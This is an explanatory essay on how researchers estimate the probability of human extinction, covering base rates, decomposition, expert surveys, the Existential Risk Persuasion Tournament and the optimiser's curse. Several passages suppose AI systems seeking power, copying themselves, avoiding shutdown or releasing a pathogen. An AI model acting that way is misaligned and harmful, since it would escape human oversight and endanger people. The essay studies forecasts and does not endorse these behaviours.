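Governments and charities that have to prioritise among hazards want probabilities, and researchers have published many. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 such claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Forty-five per cent of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion given without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument. The other methods also need opinion, usually when an analyst has to decide whether anyone would survive.

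### Methods of estimation

Counting past events is the simplest method. If a hazard has struck ten times in a million years, its annual probability is about 1 in 100,000. But a short record can easily mislead. In an example from Beard and colleagues, an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4 per cent chance of hitting Earth each year. The chance of no impact in a century is

0.996^100 ≈ 0.67,

so someone with only a hundred years of data would probably have no impacts to count. Counting the asteroids that narrowly missed would give a better estimate. A base rate also covers only the probability of the catastrophe. There is no similar count for the conditional extinction probability, so the analyst has to judge how plausible it is that the last survivors would die.

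When only smaller events have happened, researchers can extrapolate from them, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie did with terrorism and war. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal does the same with more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. titotal calculates a 3 in a billion chance that terrorism will cause extinction in the next 50 years, but advises readers not to take this figure very seriously. The trend holds over about three powers of ten in the number of deaths, and the calculation extends it over another seven. If the trend curved slightly downwards, the estimate could be 1,000 times lower.

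Millett and Snyder-Beattie's terrorism estimate is about 1 in 14,000 over 50 years, more than 20,000 times as high. It uses a curve for chemical and biological attacks only. Both calculations require a judgement that small attacks and human extinction belong on the same curve.

Some researchers adapt detailed models of influenza, climate or asteroid orbits. Beard and colleagues rate this approach highly for rigour, but few small research groups have the skills to do it well. Most of these models were not designed for the worst cases, so when one produces an extreme result, the researcher has to decide whether a real danger or a failure of the model is the more plausible explanation.

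Decomposition breaks an unprecedented event into steps that are easier to estimate. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk that influenza research would start a global pandemic. They multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity measures would fail to contain it, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Fault trees are more elaborate models that can include both steps that must all happen and steps of which any one is enough. Bayesian networks can also represent how one failure makes another more likely, but when evidence is scarce their results depend heavily on the modeller's starting probabilities.

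Joseph Carlsmith's estimate for AI shows where judgement enters a decomposition. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute list his probabilities in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI risk?* He gave a 65 per cent chance that people will be able to build AI systems capable of planning and acting strategically by 2070, and an 80 per cent chance that they will have strong incentives to do so. He put the chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than superficially attractive, dangerous ones at 40 per cent. Finally, he gave a 65 per cent chance that some systems will then seek power in ways that do enormous damage, such as more than a trillion dollars' worth. Together these give

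0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.135.

He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 5 per cent, which implies a roughly 37 per cent chance that such damage would become one. None of these figures comes from counting. Readers can see where they disagree with him, but someone who doubts that an AI system could permanently defeat humanity will replace the 37 per cent with a much smaller number.

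A few estimates use no evidence about particular hazards. The "doomsday argument" treats the present as a random moment in humanity's whole lifespan. On that assumption, there is a 2.5 per cent chance that we live in the last 2.5 per cent of it. If the species is 200,000 years old, this means a 2.5 per cent chance that it has less than

200,000 × 2.5/97.5 ≈ 5,100 years

left. Another version gives a 20 per cent chance of extinction within a century. The results depend on whether the argument counts years or people, and on whether it assumes that the risk is spread evenly over time. Beard and colleagues give such arguments their lowest score for rigour, though they think the arguments may help people choose a starting probability before they look at the evidence.

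The most common alternative is to ask people what they think. In an unpublished study that Beard and colleagues describe, David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. At first they disputed that this could happen. Manheim explained that other natural events could be catastrophic, challenged the experts to give a fundamental reason why a disease could not be, and asked what properties such a disease would need. After that, only one expert still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always be enough to prevent it.

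Manheim may have corrected a hasty dismissal. But Tversky and Kahneman found that imagining an event in detail can make it seem more probable, so the later answers are not necessarily better. A billion deaths would also fall far short of extinction. Beard and colleagues nevertheless recommend structured interviews and group discussions of this kind because they make people explain their reasons. Beard and colleagues found no method best for every purpose, since each scored low on at least one of rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness.

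### The 2008 survey and Ord's 1 in 6

Two of the most widely quoted estimates come from a survey of opinion. At the 2008 Oxford conference, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants for the probability of human extinction before 2100. The median answer was 19 per cent overall and 5 per cent for extinction by superintelligent AI. Sandberg and Bostrom said the results should be taken ["with a grain of salt"].

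In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. The largest risks he lists are AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and unforeseen dangers created by people, also at 1 in 30. He gives 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, and 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for all other natural hazards combined.

The 19 per cent estimate and Ord's 16.7 per cent measure different things. Ord's figure includes permanent collapse and other outcomes with survivors, so his probability of extinction alone must be below 16.7 per cent. His estimate also covers about twenty more years. In *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a reply to Beard and colleagues, Baum (2020) points out that the probability of a catastrophe depends on how severe an event must be to count, so an estimate has to specify the severity.

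### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

When Beard and colleagues wrote their review, no superforecasters had tried to predict human extinction. The US-based Forecasting Research Institute later asked some to do so in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and existential risk in general.

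Clancy (2024) describes the tournament's four stages in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams of either superforecasters or experts, and could revise their forecasts after a discussion. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for another round of debate and revision. Finally, everyone saw other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

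Accurate forecasts of human extinction are hard to reward because nobody would be alive to collect the prize. The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, and for persuasive written arguments. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what other superforecasters and experts would say and earned more if they were right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had proposed such measures in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for subjects where feedback on accuracy comes too slowly. As *The Extinction Tournament* notes, most of the prize money therefore rewarded something other than predicting extinction. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think carefully about what others believe, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone shares.

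Participants estimated the probability that AI would ["cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000"] by a given date. This looser definition of extinction probably raises the estimates only a little, because a catastrophe that left so few people would already have killed nearly everyone.

The organisers also asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10 per cent of people within five years. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. The last column divides the probability of extinction by the probability of a catastrophe, which gives a rough estimate of how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction.

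| Hazard and group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI: AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Engineered pathogens: superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Engineered pathogens: biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Natural pathogens: superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Natural pathogens: biorisk experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1.2% |
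| Nuclear war: superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Any cause: superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| Any cause: experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |

The superforecasters also put the chance of extinction from natural hazards other than disease at 0.0043 per cent. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the nuclear experts' median for extinction was 0.55 per cent, about seven times the superforecasters'.

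The superforecasters' estimates are largely consistent with the claim that extinction is hard to achieve, except for AI. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. They disagreed with the experts much more about how likely an AI catastrophe was than about how likely such a catastrophe would be to kill everyone.

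According to Hadshar's and the institute's summaries of the teams' written arguments about AI, sceptics stressed the resources needed to kill the millions of people who live in remote places. Others listed possible ways to do this and argued that an AI system might need to succeed only once. People make the same judgements of plausibility without numbers, and nobody had a formula for converting them into 0.38 or 3 per cent.

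The disagreement about AI was also partly about timing. The experts' median estimate for extinction by 2030 was 0.02 per cent, 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001 per cent. Their median for 2050 was 1.1 per cent, about 37 times the superforecasters', but for 2100 it was only about eight times as high. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can fully replace human labour, exists by 2070. The median rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2 to 6 per cent among the AI experts. Doubts about when such AI will arrive therefore explain part of the superforecasters' low figure, but the experts' estimate was still six times as high under that assumption.

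The superforecasters' estimates for separate causes add up to about 0.47 per cent, less than half the 1 per cent they gave for extinction from any cause. Support theory predicts the opposite, because people usually give the parts of an event a higher total probability than the whole. The superforecasters may have been allowing for combined disasters and unknown hazards. But the organisers asked about the total separately, and the medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for the total, so the difference doesn't measure unknown risk.

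*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months, discussion had not materially changed either group's views.

### The hundredfold gap on engineered pathogens

The widest disagreement was about engineered pathogens. The biorisk experts' median probability of extinction was 1 per cent, a hundred times the superforecasters'. Clancy lists the forecasts for a much milder event, an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1 per cent of people within five years. The medians for 2100 were 4 per cent for superforecasters and 10.25 per cent for experts. Any disease that quickly killed everyone would also meet this lower threshold, so dividing one probability by the other separates the two sources of disagreement:

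superforecasters: 0.01 / 4 = 0.25 per cent,

experts: 1 / 10.25 ≈ 9.8 per cent.

The experts thought such a pandemic was about 2.6 times as likely as the superforecasters did, and about 39 times as likely to cause extinction if it happened. Multiplying these two factors gives the hundredfold gap.

The catastrophe forecasts show that superforecasters and experts disagree mainly about whether an engineered pandemic that kills at least 10 per cent of people would go on to cause extinction. If such a pandemic kills 1 per cent of people, the chance that it kills at least 10 per cent is similar for both groups, with medians implying 20 per cent for superforecasters and 29 per cent for experts. If it does kill that many, the implied chance of extinction is about 1 in 80 for superforecasters and 1 in 3 for experts. This gap reflects the dispute about isolated communities, resistant individuals and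 the last survivors.

The exact ratios are unreliable because dividing medians does not give a typical forecaster's answer. Suppose three people put the chance of a catastrophe at 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and the chance of extinction if it happens at 90, 10 and 50 per cent respectively. Both medians are 50 per cent, and multiplying them suggests a 25 per cent risk of extinction. But multiplying each person's own two estimates gives 9, 5 and 45 per cent, with a median of 9 per cent.

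The experts' figure also comes from very few people. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams explains that the organisers kept questions about extinction by disease out of the main tournament because discussing them might create information hazards. Participants instead answered them in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving written reasons. Only seven biorisk experts completed the later survey, compared with 14 at the start. The median of seven answers is the fourth highest, so it is a single person's answer.

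The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by an engineered pathogen fell tenfold over the tournament, although the teams never formally debated the question. The experts' median rose slightly. These changes could reflect what participants learned from related questions, who dropped out, or how unstable estimates of such small probabilities are.

The experts' answers about particular dangers were less alarming than their 1 per cent estimate suggests. By 2050, they expected 3.4 biological weapons attacks that would kill more than 1,000 people, while the superforecasters expected two. But the experts' median forecast for attacks killing more than 100,000 was zero, and the superforecasters' was slightly above zero. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have related their overall estimates to their forecasts for particular routes to extinction, or that the experts had other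 routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. The most dangerous period might also come after 2050. Without written reasons, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

The gap matters for decisions such as whether to speed up science, which Clancy studies using both sets of forecasts. He calculates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk from new biotechnology 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, the experts' figures make faster science a bad idea for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present-day welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, it is a bad idea only for those who value that future far more highly.

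### Surveys about AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Randomly selected groups of respondents each answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". None of the questions separated extinction from disempowerment, so the results give no probability of extinction alone.

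The median was 5 per cent for a question about future AI advances in general, and 10 per cent for one about people being unable to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way that AI advances could lead to such an outcome, so the second figure should not be higher. The more specific description seems to have raised the estimate, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with floods and diplomatic crises. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the general question left the median at 5 per cent.

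Choosing the mean over the median makes an even larger difference. For the general question, the mean was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. The survey recorded AI researchers' opinions shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it cannot show what they think today.

A more recent survey, from February 2026, covered leaders in AI safety and existential risk who were about to attend a summit on the subject, so the respondents had already chosen to work on such risks. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, the mean was 34 per cent, and individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent.

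Respondents' comments reveal differences that are hidden when one question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. One respondent put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another called full extinction "fairly hard" to bring about. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means, and some would not apply the term to a future in which human preferences still had a major influence.

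| Survey | What the question counts | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction by superintelligent AI | By 2100 | 5% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by AI, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Same | By 2100 | 3% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | No date | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment through inability to control AI | No date | 10% |
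| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause | By 2100 | 25% |

The estimates of 0.38 per cent in 2022 and 25 per cent in 2026 come from different people and cover different outcomes and causes, so the table does not show a rise in the estimated risk of extinction.

### Percentages, odds and rounding

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 American college graduates, and titotal quotes the results. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave median estimates of 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw examples of low probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the missing number in "1 in X". Their median estimates fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by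 AI.

The first of these changes is a factor of 750,000 and the second a factor of 600,000. New evidence about extinction can't explain them. titotal thinks the main cause was anchoring, the tendency of uncertain estimates to stay close to a number people have just seen or have in mind. Odds of "1 in X" may pull estimates down by bringing lotteries and lightning to mind, while percentages may pull them up because in everyday life they nearly always lie between 1 and 100. At least one of the two sets of answers must be wrong by a very large factor, but we can't tell which from the experiment.

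It also cannot show how much of the change came from the format and how much from the examples, because the institute changed both at once. One reader, commenting on the institute's announcement, proposed showing some people percentages that include very unlikely events, and others odds for common events, such as 1 in 2 for a coin toss and 1 in 6 for the roll of a die. If the low answers came from the people shown the unlikely events, even though they answered in percentages, the examples would be the main cause.

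An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought that the format probably affected XPT participants less than the public, because many experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. Another reader replied that an effect a thousand times smaller than the one in the public survey would still be large. An effect of that size would change estimates by a factor of several hundred, enough to reduce the AI experts' 3 per cent to less than 1 in 10,000. The XPT did not test how the format affected its own participants.

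Changes in wording do affect specialists' estimates. Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers for the probability that machines would outperform people at every task within a given number of years, and asked others how many years it would take to reach a given probability. The date with a 50 per cent chance was 34 years away for the first group and 17 years away for the second. In the same survey, the 50 per cent date for machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but the date for every *occupation* was 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

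Rounding also distorts small probabilities. Someone who believes that the risk is 1 in 10,000 but has to answer in whole percentages must write either 0 or 1. An answer of 1 overstates their estimate a hundredfold, while 0 means that extinction is impossible, and by Bayes' rule no later evidence could raise that probability. In the XPT, seven of 163 forecasters gave extinction by AI a probability of exactly zero, and ten of 161 did so for nuclear war. Some of them may have meant only that the risk was too small to be worth quantifying.

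A few rounded or careless answers can dominate the mean of a survey while hardly moving the median. If 99 people answer one in a million and one person answers 10 per cent, the mean is about 0.1 per cent, a thousand times the answer nearly everyone gave. But if more than half the respondents round a smaller estimate up to 1 per cent, the median is also 1 per cent.

Comparisons within one survey may be more reliable than the absolute figures. The college graduates thought extinction from any cause was 2.5 times as likely as extinction by AI when they answered in percentages, and twice as likely when they answered in odds. The ratio hardly changed, although both estimates were lower in odds by a factor of more than half a million.

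## Whose judgement counts and which errors distort it

Nobody has ever correctly predicted a human extinction, so nobody is a proven expert on the subject, but several groups have relevant knowledge or skills. Virologists know how diseases spread, and some anthropologists know how small, isolated groups feed themselves. Superforecasters are practised at turning scattered evidence into probabilities, while existential risk researchers study how a catastrophe might unfold from beginning to end. Karger, one of the XPT's organisers, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that policy debates already rely on unstated forecasts of these risks. He wanted to record what experts and accurate forecasters believe, even though both groups might be wrong.

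### Experts on what?

A specialist who knows a great deal about how likely a catastrophe is may know very little about whether anyone would survive it. Williams lists the backgrounds of the XPT's 14 biorisk experts. Six worked on health security, two on technology policy, two on forecasting infectious disease, and four on computational biology, synthetic biology or bioengineering. Eight of the 14 were graduate students. The group was reasonably well placed to judge whether somebody might create a dangerous pathogen, but the XPT had no separate group of experts on how small, isolated communities survive.

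The choice of expert can change the answer a great deal. In the XPT, the biorisk experts' medians were 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity and 1 per cent for one that causes extinction, which implies a one in three chance that extinction would follow such a pandemic. The superforecasters' medians were 0.8 per cent and 0.01 per cent, which implies a chance of about 1 in 80. Someone who trusts the biorisk experts on the pandemic and the superforecasters on whether extinction would follow would multiply 3 per cent by about 1 in 80 and get 0.04 per cent. The reverse choice gives 0.8 per cent times one in three, or 0.27 per cent.

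Williams also compares the XPT results with earlier estimates of the risk from disease, including one from the forecasting website Metaculus and one from a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong. Pamlin and Armstrong estimated the chance of an "infinite impact", meaning the end of humanity or a collapse with no recovery.

| Who made the estimate | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 3.3% | Existential catastrophe by 2120 |
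| Oxford conference participants, 2008 | 2.05% | Extinction by 2100 |
| XPT biorisk experts | 1.01% | Fewer than 5,000 survivors by 2100 |
| Metaculus forecasters, 2021 | 0.17% | Population falls by more than 95% by 2100 |
| XPT superforecasters | 0.012% | Fewer than 5,000 survivors by 2100 |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | 0.01% | Infinite impact by 2115 |

The Metaculus forecasters were judging a much milder event than the XPT experts were, yet they thought it six times less likely. Existential risk researchers tend to give higher estimates, but Pamlin and Armstrong, who also wrote about existential risk, gave the lowest.

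### Do most experts doubt the biological risk?

David Thorstad wrote on his blog that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's estimate for biological risk. He cited a group of health researchers from King's College, an expert panel that one of them had convened, and a paper by David Sarpong and colleagues. One reader counted two papers with seven authors in total and a panel of four. Another asked how many experts there were and what share of them Thorstad had counted. This second reader also complained that he had reported the fall in the XPT superforecasters' estimate but not the rise in the biorisk experts' estimate, from 0.7 to 1 per cent. The same reader thought 1 per cent was too close to Ord's 3.3 per cent to count as deep scepticism.

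The objection to the word "most" is sound, because eleven people are enough to show that informed sceptics exist, but not that they are a majority. Much of the published scepticism also concerns how hard it is to make biological weapons, so it bears on the chance of a pandemic more than on whether a very bad one would kill everyone. But Thorstad's main argument doesn't depend on what most experts believe. In his interview with Pierson and Gibert, he objected to speculative claims about existential risk because they lack good evidence.

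The XPT does not establish what most experts think either. About 42 per cent of its experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. A recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked anyone interested to start by answering questions about their views on existential risk. The organisers told a reader of Williams's post that they expected their biorisk experts to be more worried than, for example, people at the Global Health Security Conference. They added that it was unclear which group a representative sample should come from.

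Recruitment of this kind can turn a minority view into the median. Suppose that only 20 per cent of all biorisk specialists would put the risk at 1 per cent or more. The median of a random sample of seven, the number who completed the final XPT survey, would have about a 3 per cent chance of being that high. If recruitment tripled these specialists' share to 60 per cent, the chance would be 71 per cent. The 20 and 60 per cent shares are hypothetical. Attending a meetup doesn't make anyone wrong, and some people may have joined the movement because they had studied the risks carefully and found them serious. But surveying them cannot show how many others studied the same risks and were unconvinced.

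A self-selected group's risk estimates can differ widely from those of researchers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at Harvard University who came to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about 180 people present, 89 responded both before and after the event. Beforehand, their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50 per cent, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023.

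Some of that gap comes from the question. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and asked them to choose a range instead of giving a number. AI had also advanced in the two years between the surveys. A second question allows a better comparison because other polls used the same wording. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in 2023 and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who chose to attend a talk on human extinction were probably already worried about it.

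The event raised their estimates further, to a median of about 70 per cent. The median exaggerates the change because it moved from one range to the next, while the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Nine of the 15 people who had known little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience may have felt social pressure to give higher answers after the talk.

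### Why debate changed so few minds

Some newcomers at Harvard changed their answers in about an hour, but XPT participants barely changed theirs in four months. The XPT result seems odd given a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises. Under the theorem, people must agree if they reason perfectly by Bayes' rule, started with the same probabilities, know each other's current probabilities, and know that the others are rational.

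Real people begin with different probabilities, and that alone can keep them apart. Bayes' rule can be written in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.1 per cent and a worried researcher at 25 per cent, and both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The sceptic moves to 0.3 per cent and the researcher to 50 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet the gap between them has doubled.

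Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would arrive in time to embarrass them. They note that people who were very worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These people may also have sincerely believed that the danger will come later, when AI systems are more powerful. But it is harder for that belief to explain why they overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

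Some critics thought the participants hadn't engaged enough. One participant later wrote that only about a third of his group had joined the discussion, and that one member believed humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation in a smaller study in April and May 2023. The study brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*). The concerned group came through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

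Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and learned to summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates explained that politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the debate.

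Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether an independent evaluator like METR would conclude that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated, whereas the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

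The groups did agree about some large questions. The sceptics saw a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the concerned group 88 per cent. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would lead to some very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery, and the concerned group 40 per cent. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

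One remaining disagreement was whether killing every human would still be hard for an advanced AI system, but this explains only part of the gap between the groups. The concerned group gave a 32 per cent chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of people within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1 per cent, so their estimates for mass death alone differed by a factor of 32. Dividing each group's estimate for existential catastrophe by its estimate for mass death gives about 63 per cent for the concerned group and 12 per cent for the sceptics, a further factor of five. This split is rough because the study also counted a collapse lasting a million years as an existential catastrophe, and such a collapse could happen without so many sudden deaths.

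Stubborn disagreement is common in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports responses from scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents. When asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34 per cent described a change, 24 per cent described none and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, whereas people who disagree about extinction in 2100 have much less to test.

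### How the short-term forecasts have fared

By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the XPT's 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters and the experts both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance by then, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for the experts.

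Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. The experts may have expected faster technological change across the board, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

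Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than the simple rules of assuming that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, and anyone who always predicts no catastrophe will have an excellent record until one happens.

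The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't favour the experts or the superforecasters. Humanity's survival to 2030 would also provide little evidence about which group is right. The experts put the probability of extinction by AI before then at 0.02 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.0001 per cent. Someone who initially thought the groups equally likely to be right would raise their confidence in the superforecasters only from 50 to 50.005 per cent if humanity survived.

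Short-term forecasting records can still test parts of an argument. The superforecasters' errors about AI are a reason to distrust their predictions of when very capable systems will arrive. But the sceptics in the 2023 study already expected such systems this century and still gave a low risk, so correcting their dates would not necessarily change their conclusion. Benchmark results also can't tell us how many people would survive on remote islands. When more questions resolve in 2030, researchers will be able to check whether people who are accurate over eight years hold different views about extinction from those who are accurate over two.

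### The optimiser's curse

Ranking uncertain estimates creates an error even when nobody is biased. Suppose two hazards each have a true probability of 1 per cent, and an analyst is equally likely to estimate each at 0.5 or 1.5 per cent. Each estimate is right on average. But at least one of them will be 1.5 per cent in three cases out of four, so the higher estimate will average

0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.25 per cent,

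which is a quarter too high. This is the optimiser's curse. Bidders at auctions face a version of it, since the winner is often the person who most overestimated what the item was worth, and careful bidders offer less than their own valuation to allow for this.

The error grows quickly when estimates can be wrong by powers of ten. If *n* hazards are equally dangerous and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the highest estimate is typically too high by a factor of about

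10^(σ × mₙ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors in powers of ten, and mₙ is the average maximum of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. mₙ is about 1.54 for ten hazards and 2.51 for 100. If σ is 2, the highest estimate is about 1,200 times too high with ten hazards and about 100,000 times too high with 100.

titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, simulated this process with hazards that differ in danger. Each run contains 100 threats. Their true probabilities start at 1 in 10 million and follow a power law, in which a tenth as many threats exceed any level ten times higher. About two-thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth, a spread that titotal based on how widely experts disagree in surveys. In one run, the threat that appeared most dangerous had an estimated probability of 6.64 per cent and a true probability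 of 0.00002 per cent. The median overestimate across thousands of runs was about 60,000 times.

| Change to the model | Typical overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| None | 60,000 times |
| 10 threats instead of 100 | About 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats | About 1 million times |
| Estimates are on average 1,000 times too low | About 10 times |
| More varied threats and smaller errors | More than 100 times |

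titotal added the last case after a commenter objected that the true probabilities in the model varied too little and the errors too much. The overestimate shrank a great deal but did not disappear. It can disappear if several assumptions change together, for instance if there are few threats, small errors and a strong tendency to underestimate. It can also disappear if one assumption is extreme enough, such as estimates that are on average a million times too low.

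Another commenter objected that the model leaves out really dangerous threats almost by definition. Under titotal's power law, each threat has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a true probability above 1 per cent, so the chance that any of the 100 threats is that dangerous is only about 1 in 1,000. titotal set the scale so that the top estimates resembled published ones, and admits that nobody can measure the true distribution.

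The objection matters because the right correction depends on what threats are like before anyone estimates them. If true probabilities also follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the corrected estimate is

corrected x = μ + (x − μ) × τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where x is the logarithm of the original estimate, μ is the logarithm of a typical threat's probability, τ is the spread of the true values and σ is the spread of the errors. Take an estimate of 1 in 100 with a σ of 2. If a typical threat has a probability of 1 in a million and τ is 1, the corrected figure is about 1 in 160,000. If τ is 2, it is 1 in 10,000. If τ is 2 and a typical threat has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it is about 1 in 320. The same estimate is then too high by a factor of 1,600, 100 or 3, and no survey of opinion can tell us which.

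Combining many people's estimates should reduce the error. If 16 people made independent errors with a σ of 2, averaging their estimates on a logarithmic scale would reduce σ to 0.5. The highest estimate among 100 equally dangerous threats would then be about 18 times too high instead of 100,000 times. But averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. titotal argues that debate can't be relied on to remove them either, since it changed few minds even among the XPT's most active participants.

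titotal also thinks shared errors explain why different groups keep ranking AI first, although random errors should produce different winners. On this account, a few early writers overestimated the risk from AI and their views spread through a close-knit community. A critic replied that many people had identified the danger independently, often before anyone ranked it, and that newer evidence about AI systems has strengthened the case. The XPT gives the critic some support. Few of the superforecasters had links to effective altruism, yet they too thought AI by far the most likely of the listed hazards to cause extinction. They had read many of the same arguments, though, so their ranking isn't fully independent.

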